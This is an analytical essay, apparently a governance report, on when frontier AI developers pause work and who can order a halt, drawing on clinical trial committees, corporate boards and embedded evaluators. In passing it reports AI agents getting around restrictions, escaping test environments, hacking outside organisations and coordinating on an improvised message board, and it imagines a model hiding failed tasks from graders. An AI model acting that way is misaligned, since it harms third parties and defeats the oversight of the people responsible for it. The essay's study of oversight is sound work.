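On a favourable reading, the halts show that a frontier developer will sometimes stop work that matters to it, which cynics deny. OpenAI delayed its most important model, abandoned a training run and publicly disclosed embarrassing failures. It did so before an expected share listing, while losing money and competing with a faster-growing rival. It also said it expected to "hit pause" again, which makes the next pause easier to order and easier for investors to accept. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI had "done a good thing" by pausing use of the long-running model and describing the episode in detail.

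Mowshowitz also objected that, although OpenAI had added monitoring and reduced the number of incidents in practice, he saw little sign that it had cured the underlying fault, which is that the model gets around its restrictions when this helps it finish a task. If he is right, a developer could repeatedly pause, fix the latest failure and resume work, only for a more capable model to fail in a new way. The escape in September fits this pattern, since it came a month after OpenAI had announced stronger isolation for its research.

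Sceptics can also point out that OpenAI decided for itself when to stop, how much to halt, and when it was safe to resume. Except for the largest planned run, it did not halt its main training work for much more than two weeks at a time, and none of the halts stopped a product that customers were paying for. A developer that cared only about its share price might have done much the same after a public break-in.

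Some invented figures can illustrate how much short and long pauses should change an open-minded outsider's view. She starts with 50 percent confidence that a developer is committed, meaning it would accept a very large loss for the sake of safety. If, after an incident like the one in July, a committed developer would pause for two weeks 90 percent of the time, and an uncommitted one would do so 60 percent of the time to protect its reputation, then seeing that pause should raise her confidence from 50 to 60 percent. If a committed developer would accept a three-month halt 40 percent of the time and an uncommitted one only 5 percent of the time, then seeing a halt that long should raise her confidence from 50 to 89 percent.

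Based on what OpenAI has done so far, a director or an official can reasonably expect it to halt a training run again after a clear breach of its security. They have much less reason to expect it to shelve a finished model because of ambiguous test results.

### Whether Anthropic should have paused

When Anthropic faced the same question in August, it cited a 186-page risk report and argued that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, The Next Web reports. OpenAI announced its own pause a few days later, and several commentators saw this as a role reversal because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company.

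But counting pauses is a bad way to compare developers' caution. OpenAI had left some runs unmonitored and needed time to fix that. A developer that had monitored everything from the start would have had less reason to halt. Outsiders who praised companies simply for pausing would favour those that had neglected their safeguards.

Anthropic's own policy did not require a halt, so a rival's halt does not by itself make Anthropic's decision a failure to stop. METR, which reviewed one part of the risk report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR was examining the danger from AI that speeds up AI research, not the danger that a model might break out of a test and attack somebody.

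By late September, TechSpot notes, Anthropic had admitted that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. If this happened before August, Anthropic's safeguards had already failed to prevent the kind of incident that had led OpenAI to pause. If it happened afterwards, the company had been too confident in August. Its August claim could still hold if the test ran without the safeguards described in the risk report. But models can do real damage during tests, so an argument for continuing should cover tests too.

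Anthropic may have been right that a disaster was unlikely and still have overstated how well it could contain smaller failures. If so, its decision to continue was defensible but poorly justified. In November, it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported. Either it was more worried about the newer models or it had become less sure of its safeguards. This pause applied to release, whereas OpenAI's had extended to training.

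To judge whether the August decision was correct, an outsider would need to know what Anthropic knew at the time. That includes a dated list of incidents, including those in tests, the share of training and evaluation runs that its monitors covered, and the full results of outside testers' attempts to get past the safeguards, including failures. If these showed few gaps, continuing was a sound judgement, and a pause would have delayed useful work for little benefit.

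The same records could show whether Anthropic was able to decide to pause. Before the results came in, somebody at the company should have written down how many escapes or missed alerts would lead it to pause. If the August results fell below that number, the decision not to pause is some evidence of good judgement. Without a number set in advance, even a correct decision is little evidence of what Anthropic would have done with worse results.

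## Giving the decision to people who do not gain from continuing

OpenAI halted work in 2026, and Anthropic decided in August that it didn't need to. In both cases, the company that would lose by stopping made the decision. Drug companies face a similar conflict. A company may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a new medicine by the time early results suggest that it is harming patients. So in many large trials, the company lets an outside group, called a data monitoring committee, see those results first.

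### How a clinical trial separates the two roles

A data monitoring committee usually has at least three members. Most are doctors who know the disease, at least one is a statistician, and some committees add an ethicist or a patient representative. Members can't run the trial or hold a significant stake in the company sponsoring it. The company usually picks them and pays them a fee, so they still have some reason to please it. But the fee doesn't depend on what they recommend, and most have full-time jobs elsewhere.

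In a typical trial, the patients, their doctors and the sponsor's managers don't know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. A separate statistician has access to the group assignments and shows the committee how each group is doing. Nobody else sees this comparison while the trial is running. If managers knew that the drug was slightly ahead after six months, they would be tempted to stop the trial while the figures looked good.

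Before the committee sees any results, it agrees with the sponsor on a charter that sets out when it will look at the data and how strong the results must be for it to recommend stopping. These limits matter because each extra look adds a chance of a false alarm. Statisticians measure the gap between the two groups with z, the difference between them divided by the typical size of a chance difference. By convention, a z beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as significant, because a drug that does nothing produces one only 5 percent of the time. But if a committee looks at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as z passes 1.96, about 14 percent of the time it will wrongly conclude that a useless drug has an effect.

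In 1979, the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a set of boundaries that corrects for this. With five planned looks, the z required at look number k is 2.04 × √(5/k):

| Look | Share of the data collected | z required | How often one look at a useless drug would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 1 in 800 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 1 in 120 |
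| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 1 in 44 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 1 in 24 |

These boundaries bring the chance of a false positive over the whole trial back to 5 percent. They require overwhelming evidence at the start, when there are few results, and little more than the usual amount at the end. Committees often accept weaker evidence when a drug seems to be doing harm.

An AI developer can make a dangerous model look safe by rerunning a safety test and reporting only the best result. Suppose the model has a 5 percent chance of passing each test by luck. If the company runs five independent tests, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 23 percent. A charter could prevent this by fixing the number of attempts and requiring the company to report all of them.

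The committee usually only recommends and the sponsor decides, but the recommendation can carry great weight. On Saturday, December 2, 2006, the committee overseeing a trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib told the company that 82 patients taking it had died, compared with 51 in the group not taking it. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on the drug, but it ended the trial that day. Its shares fell by about a tenth the following Monday.

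A sponsor and its committee can also disagree. On March 22, 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79 percent effective in a large, mainly American trial. The committee had seen newer results and complained to the company that its figures were outdated and could mislead people. It also told the US government's infectious disease institute, which made the concern public within a day. AstraZeneca published an updated figure of 76 percent that week. The dispute was about a press release, so it doesn't show what a sponsor would do if it objected to stopping a trial. But the government had helped set up this committee, and its members could complain to a government agency that the company couldn't ignore.

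### Five questions about whoever decides

A fully independent decision-maker holds no stake in the outcome, and the people who gain from continuing don't pay, appoint or have the power to remove them. Few real arrangements meet that standard. An assessor can find out how close one comes, and whether it would work, by asking:

- Who appoints and removes the members?
- What are they paid, and what do they own?
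- What do they see without having to ask?
- What can they order?
- Would the people who have to carry out the order obey it?

Data monitoring committees do best on the third question, because they see the results before the sponsor does. They look weak on the fourth, because they can only make recommendations. Regulators make up for this, because a drug company needs their approval to sell its product and they can ask what the committee advised.

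### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board once looked strong on most of these questions. A nonprofit controlled the company, its board could dismiss the chief executive, and its outside directors held no shares. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman. He returned four days later, and most of those four lost their seats.

The board never presented its decision as a safety stop. It said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). A law firm's review later attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the board would have struggled to judge whether a safety stop was needed.

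The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it needed other people's cooperation to keep the company running without him. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and had no seat on the board. Within three days of the dismissal, it offered Altman a new research laboratory to run. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him there unless the board resigned. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal in doubt. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. The first interim chief executive sided with the staff, so the board had to find another over the weekend.

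These events don't prove that OpenAI's staff would defy an order to halt a dangerous model. The directors had removed a popular leader and given almost no reasons, so employees had little cause to take their side. A two-month halt backed by test results would have been much easier for them to accept, but the same people would have had the same reasons to resist a long halt. The outside directors had nothing to gain from continuing, but they depended on employees, investors and a business partner who did.

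### What OpenAI's safety committee can order

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as one of its members. He left that September, when Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, took over as chair. The Decoder also listed the head of the website Quora, a retired general and a former Sony executive as members at the time. According to OpenAI (2025), the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

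In October 2025, OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Anthropic's. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on conditions. Those in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) include the following:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
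- The committee can halt a release even if the model is below the company's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.

The attorney general must also receive advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the conversion, called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first plan.

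These are strong terms. The power to halt a release that the thresholds would allow is particularly useful, because a company can't get around it by arguing over whether a model has reached Critical. But the memorandum mentions this power only for releases. The approval right might also cover training, testing and internal use, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security decision.

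The committee has used its power to delay releases. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that a body with some independence has held up a frontier developer's releases, but its value depends on details that OpenAI hasn't disclosed. The lack of resistance would be impressive if the company missed a launch that investors were expecting, but less so if it waited ten days for a test report, which would have done it little harm.

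The committee's independence is also incomplete. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who wasn't also on the company's. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), a second such director was required within a year, by late October. OpenAI had not named one by the time of Not For Private Gain's review. It had added two directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, even though the committee's members all work part-time.

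The nonprofit also stands to lose from a long stop, because it owns OpenAI shares worth close to $200 billion and plans to spend the money on charity. The rule about considering only the mission doesn't fully solve this, since a director, like Anthropic's founders, could have unselfish reasons to protect money meant for charity. The earlier experiments on conflicted judgement also suggest that telling people to ignore an interest may not stop it from influencing them.

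The break-in at Hugging Face shows that the committee's power to halt work, however well drafted, may be useless if the committee doesn't hear about warning signs. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since May 12. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. The company patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later, and the attack followed. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation, but it isn't known whether the committee heard about any of the earlier warnings.

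The committee could see much more without hiring a large staff. OpenAI's monitoring software already sends alerts to the company's safety and security teams, and it could also send them to someone who works only for the committee. That person could receive a weekly list of every evaluation that staff had stopped or considered stopping. The list would have included the June 27 decision.

### Anthropic's executives and its trust

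At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the safety policy, normally make the decision, and both work for the company. They approve each risk report and any training or release plans that follow from it. They then share the report and their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who choose most of the directors.

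In one case, Anthropic's policy requires the board and the trust to approve the risk report as well. This applies when the argument that rivals' models would create much of the same danger anyway plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. A check is sensible here because that argument is tempting for anyone who wants to continue. But an executive can avoid the check by arguing instead that the danger is low in absolute terms. The policy also leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who could therefore end up deciding whether the trustees get a vote.

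The chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a founder and owns a large stake in the company. In 2024, Anthropic gave the other post to Jared Kaplan, also a founder. Both may be scrupulous, but anyone who wants the decision made by people who don't gain from continuing has to rely on the trust.

The trust has five seats, one of them empty as of late October. The members are Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. They receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but no shares, and Anthropic's listing papers describe them as "financially disinterested". *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post written shortly before the company filed those papers, explains that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.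 So no executive can simply dismiss a trustee who causes trouble. On the first two questions, the trust is better than OpenAI's committee.

The trust is weaker in what it can order the company to do. Its main power is to elect and remove four of the seven directors. The trustees can also give advice, request an outside review of a risk report, and approve the choice of reviewer. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop the company's decisions, but this is true only of a risk report that relies on the argument about rivals. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the listing papers give the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy.

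To stop work on a model against the chief executive's wishes, the trustees would first have to learn of the problem, from a briefing or from a report that the executives had already approved. They could then ask the board to intervene. If it refused, they could replace the directors they had chosen, and the new majority could order a halt or dismiss the chief executive. The halt would still depend on the staff complying. This process could take weeks, and it would end in the same kind of confrontation that OpenAI's board lost in 2023.

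As of late October, one of the trust's four board seats was empty, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. Under the rules loops describes, the chief executive breaks ties. If that rule survived the listing, Amodei could keep his own project going even if all three of the trust's directors voted to halt it. The trustees could prevent this by filling the seat.

The other detail concerns one of the four directors. If the trustees want to appoint this director, or to remove them without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and send the question to a staff vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). The trust needs that fourth seat for its majority, so in a dispute over a costly stop, the deciding vote could fall to employees who would each lose a lot of money if the project stopped. They may well vote on principle anyway, and they know the company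 better than any outsider.

### What the founders' share changes

When Anthropic went public in November, it gave a company owned by its seven founders a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, including the election of every director the trust doesn't choose. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's, and the share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

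The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* says the supervoting power is meant to protect the founders from pressure by outside shareholders. That could make it easier to stop a project, because investors couldn't vote the founders out if Anthropic halted a model for six months and its share price halved. Amazon and Google, which sell Anthropic's models, hold mainly non-voting stock. OpenAI's directors had no comparable protection from Microsoft in 2023, although Microsoft's influence came from its money and job offers rather than votes.

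The same share also protects founders who refuse to stop. Shareholders who thought a project was reckless couldn't outvote them, and only the trust could change most of the board. It therefore matters whether anybody can abolish the trust. Its share has no expiry date, and loops found nothing in the company's pre-listing charter that let other shareholders override it. But the agreement that governs the trust was not public then, and loops presumed that it let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Because the founders now control half of the votes, an assessor should ask to see any such clause.

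Meta, which owns Facebook and develops AI models, has no such trust. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, is chair and chief executive and controls more than half of the votes, though he owns less than 15 percent of the shares. The directors can advise him or resign, but he could replace them if they tried to overrule him. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* places Anthropic's plan in the same tradition of founder control.

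One advantage of this arrangement is that Zuckerberg could stop a model the same day if he became convinced it was dangerous, and no investor could remove him for it. But the decision depends entirely on his judgement, and he has more to lose from a fall in Meta's share price than almost anyone. Not For Private Gain notes that Meta's models got into another organisation's systems because a test was left open to the internet by mistake, so this is already a practical concern.

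### The case against independent deciders

Outsiders usually know less, so they may reject good projects along with bad ones, as the outsider did in the earlier example. None of Anthropic's trustees has made a career of training AI models, so they would have to rely on specialists to interpret a strange test result. This objection is strongest against a committee without staff. A court can decide a case about bridge design even if the judge is not an engineer, because each side brings experts and has to answer the other side's. Kolter's appointment also shows that a company can find a chair who knows the field.

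Outsiders are also slow. A committee that meets every month can't deal with a model that has just reached the internet, but engineers can stop the run at once and leave the committee to decide whether it restarts. The outsiders then have days to think about the decision the company is most tempted to rush. OpenAI's halt in September could have worked like this, with its safety committee publicly confirming that the new defences were good enough.

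Capture is harder to prevent. Committee members get most of their information from the executives they oversee, and over time they may come to like those executives and share their outlook. Someone who strongly opposed the project probably wouldn't have been offered a seat or accepted one. Trustees who choose their own successors can keep out critics as well as company loyalists. Fixed, non-renewable terms would help, as would reserving one seat for a person nominated from outside the AI industry.

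Another objection is that such a committee is undemocratic. If five unelected people can stop a product that millions use, their mistakes matter too, and it isn't obvious who could correct those mistakes. Like government officials, they may also lean towards stopping for fear of being blamed. OpenAI's dismissed directors had to answer to almost nobody, and many of the people they affected thought they had acted badly. But whoever can overrule or remove committee members can also put pressure on them, so a committee can't be both fully accountable to the company and fully independent of it.

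Limiting outsiders' power to order a pause is better than abolishing it. The invented company could let a committee of three outsiders pause the project for up to 60 days. The committee would have to publish its reasons within a week, and could renew the pause once if tests still showed the fault. After that, the company could resume only by defending its decision in a published reply and waiting another 30 days, which would give a regulator or a court time to act. If the committee was mistaken, the whole process would delay the company by at most five months.

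### What pressure has tested so far

| | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's trust | Meta's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members | The nonprofit's board, which largely overlaps with the company's | The existing trustees | In effect, Zuckerberg |
| Financial stake | No pay tied to a release is known, but the nonprofit holds close to $200 billion in shares | Pay but no shares | Directors receive shares |
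| What they see without asking | The chair gets the information that goes to the company's board | Regular briefings, and risk reports after executives approve them | What management reports |
| What they can order | A halt to a release, and possibly more | New directors; a veto on some risk reports | On paper, a new chief executive |
| Would people obey? | Yes, for at least two delays of unknown cost | Untested | Not if Zuckerberg objected |

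OpenAI's board failed the harshest test so far in 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive. Its legal authority was undisputed, but that authority held for less than a week against opposition from the staff, the investors and Microsoft. Anthropic's trust would also have to fall back on the power to dismiss a chief executive in a serious dispute. OpenAI's safety committee has a narrower power, and people have obeyed its decisions, though there is no sign yet that they have required the company to give up much. Anthropic's trust has appointed directors, but there is no public record of it blocking a model. Amodei announced the November pause in releases himself, so it does not show what would happen if he and the trustees disagreed.

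Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. An assessor can start before any crisis. At OpenAI, the records of the two formal delays would show how long each one lasted, what it cost, and whether executives had planned to launch sooner. At Anthropic, the assessor could ask the trustees to rehearse a dispute with the chief executive over a finished model, using the actual voting rules and staff vote. The rehearsal should also cover who would run the company if he resigned that night, because OpenAI's board did not have a good answer to that question when it needed one.

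## Getting the evidence to outsiders

The power to stop a project is of little use to people who hear only what those who gain from continuing choose to tell them. Anthropic's trustees could rehearse a dispute over a finished model, but in a real case they might never learn that there was anything to dispute. OpenAI's safety committee may have been in that position before the attack on Hugging Face.

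Those people don't need to lie. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic estimated that its research had sped up by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. It thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that a factor above 2 "seems plausible". The public statement matched the company's best guess, but an official who read nothing else would have had little idea how unsure Anthropic was that the factor was below 2.

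### What a clean report is worth

Suppose one model in twenty is dangerous. An evaluator who can examine everything would catch 90 percent of the dangerous ones and never raise a false alarm. If she finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. A second evaluator, who sees only a few tests that the company picked, would catch 20 percent. If he finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 4 percent. If the break-even risk is 1 percent, the first evaluator's clean report is a good reason to continue, but the second's barely weakens the case for stopping. In both cases the company could truthfully announce that an outside evaluator had found no danger.

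Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A model can do harm inside the company long before its public release. Much of the risk depends on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. The Hugging Face attack happened during development, so a check just before release could not have caught it.

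### A plan for auditing the whole company

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to examine a developer's security, hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Auditors would check whether the company's safety claims are true and whether it follows its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They would see training records, minutes of safety decisions and figures on how the company allocates its chips, and would interview staff.

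The proposal grades audits by how far a reader can rely on them. Level 1 is the best of current practice and depends heavily on what the company provides. Level 2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more confidential information and covers the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. Only a Level 4 audit could rule out serious deception by the company, so for now a director has to allow for that possibility even in a good audit.

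Brundage and colleagues would keep auditors independent by making them disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit with government-approved standards could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. Auditors would also state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when one of them failed. Under that rule, any assurance about OpenAI's September run would have lapsed when the model reached the internet.

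Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might do this work, so they have a stake in the plan too. The plan also covers only how to find things out, and somebody else would still have to decide whether to stop a project.

### When Anthropic must accept an outside review

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy requires outside review only when a risk report covers a model past the threshold for AI research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has passed the threshold. Any one of the chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the trust can declare the report too heavily redacted.

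The terms are fairly strong once they apply. Reviewers get a report with only legally required redactions. Neither reviewers nor their superiors can have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a relative, partner or housemate who works there. Reviewers must publish their view of the report's reasoning and of whether the redactions in the public version were fair, and Anthropic can't stop them from criticising its conduct.

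The review comes late, because reviewers receive the report only after the chief executive has approved it. They then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier. The compulsory rule did not cover the August report, but METR reviewed it and published the review on November 5, almost four months after the models were assessed in July. If METR had found a serious danger, it could have warned the company privately, but the public would have learned of it only after the models had been in use for months.

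A review can still improve what a company tells the public. METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and published a review, then an updated version. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match changes already discussed.

The amount of evidence the public can check varies widely. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. METR's November assessment of Anthropic was much more heavily redacted. Anthropic said the missing details could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable safety concern as well as a commercial one, but the redactions leave the public knowing least about the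 danger that Anthropic's threshold is meant to detect. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had affected its evidence, and it listed what it could and couldn't discuss.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague to simply verify. If evaluators publish what they found and how, other scientists can reach their own conclusions, and a company gains less from hiring a friendly evaluator.

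### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks, and committed Anthropic to the idea immediately. On September 12, Sam Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI too.

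Anthropic was the first developer to provide this access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive it, and that the company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people. Based on the staff equity figures given earlier, Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, or nearly 900 for each member of the METR team. Six people can learn a lot if they may search the company's records freely, but they can't follow every project.

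OpenAI chose four organisations for its first phase of embedded assessments: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research has six people on the project for four months. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

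The evaluators' access is much narrower than an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo Research's team may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that the industry has no standards for this work yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

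Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently. Suppose the invented company had the same terms, and a tester mentioned over lunch that the new model had concealed four failed tasks from its graders. The evaluators could publish this if they found the test logs. If they couldn't get the logs and the company declined to confirm the story, they could reveal only that it had declined and explain how this limited their conclusions. A careful reader would learn something from that, but much less than from a report that the model had concealed four failures.

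In early December, Apollo Research said the limits were too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Its head of research complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Mowshowitz praised the choice of organisations and was glad the pilot was happening, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). That conclusion seems right. The pilot may lead to something better, but a clean report from it would be closer to the second evaluator's result in the example than to the first's.

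Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its terms in unusual detail, which makes them easy to compare with Anthropic's:

| | Compulsory review of an Anthropic risk report | METR's team at Anthropic | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders see | The nearly complete report, with answers to some questions | Internal tools and information, much as an employee would | A few models, selected safety tests and many transcripts, for six weeks |
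| Who pays | The policy doesn't say | Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace, but pays no fee |
| Who may publish | The reviewer, except for confidential details | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | Transluce, after redactions, but nothing on models OpenAI uses only internally |
| What follows a bad finding | A public disagreement | A public report | Full findings go to OpenAI's safety committee |

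### Who pays the evaluator

Credit-rating agencies show what can go wrong when the company being examined pays the examiner. Since the 1970s, most of their income has come from the issuers of the bonds they rate, and an issuer that dislikes one agency's opinion can try another. In 2006, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. The US commission that investigated the financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given that rating in 2006. Moody's was also wrong about house prices, as nearly everyone was, so the fees don't explain the whole failure.

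Accountants had a similar scandal. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from consulting for it. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred accounting firms from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and set up a body to inspect the firms. Companies still pay for their audits, but a committee of directors now hires the auditor, which managers used to do.

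Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. In an experiment there, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

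Frontier developers could pay into a similar fund, and an outside body could assign evaluators for fixed terms. There are currently few competent evaluators to assign. OpenAI has endorsed two California bills that might help, one on approving independent safety assessors and one on standards for AI auditors (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that an evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the developer. Anthropic announced its evaluation partnership with Accenture the day the letter appeared. Accenture seems to fail this condition, because the two companies had launched a joint business group in December 2025 to help other firms adopt Claude. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states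 that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. One billion dollars is less than a week of Anthropic's recent revenue. Goodfire has a different conflict. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. He also thinks Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks a lot like contracting.

An evaluator can depend on a company without taking a fee. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that METR receives computing credits from AI developers. METR also can't do its most valuable work if they stop giving it access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too closely tied to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties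 to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic's review rules exclude relatives and housemates but not friends.

METR's reports have some value despite this criticism. METR told the public that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold before the company declared it, which a captured evaluator would have avoided doing. But Gyges is right about authority, and METR's willingness to publish such findings doesn't solve that problem.

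### Findings that nobody has to act on

Embedded evaluators have less power than the bank supervisors Amodei compares them to. A bank supervisor works for the government, which can order the bank to change its practices, and the bank can't remove her. An embedded evaluator is there at the developer's invitation and can only write a report. If the report is unfavorable, the executives may fix the problem, dispute the finding or carry on.

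Reports can change what companies do. In 2026, outsiders from METR had deep access to OpenAI's internal monitoring and found gaps that the company then acted on. But a company gives up much less by fixing a monitoring gap than by abandoning a model, so we can't infer from this how OpenAI would respond to a finding that called for a long halt. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on decisions.

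If evaluators had a veto, a company would have a reason to admit fewer of them and show them less, because a bad finding would halt its work. Anthropic's old policy similarly gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed. While access is voluntary, evaluators may have to choose between seeing a lot and having the power to stop a project. Compulsory access would remove the need to choose. Amodei earlier called for mandatory third-party tests and a government agency that could block dangerous models, according to The Decoder.

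A developer could meanwhile bind itself by contract. In the sample rule, an outside auditor declares whether the trigger has been met, and if it has, the project stops automatically. A weaker version would let an evaluator delay the project's next stage until it had finished its report, so the project would no longer continue by default when the report was late or missing.

### What employees can report

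Employees see things that outsiders don't think to ask about. California's SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious AI accidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and update their directors on those reports every quarter.

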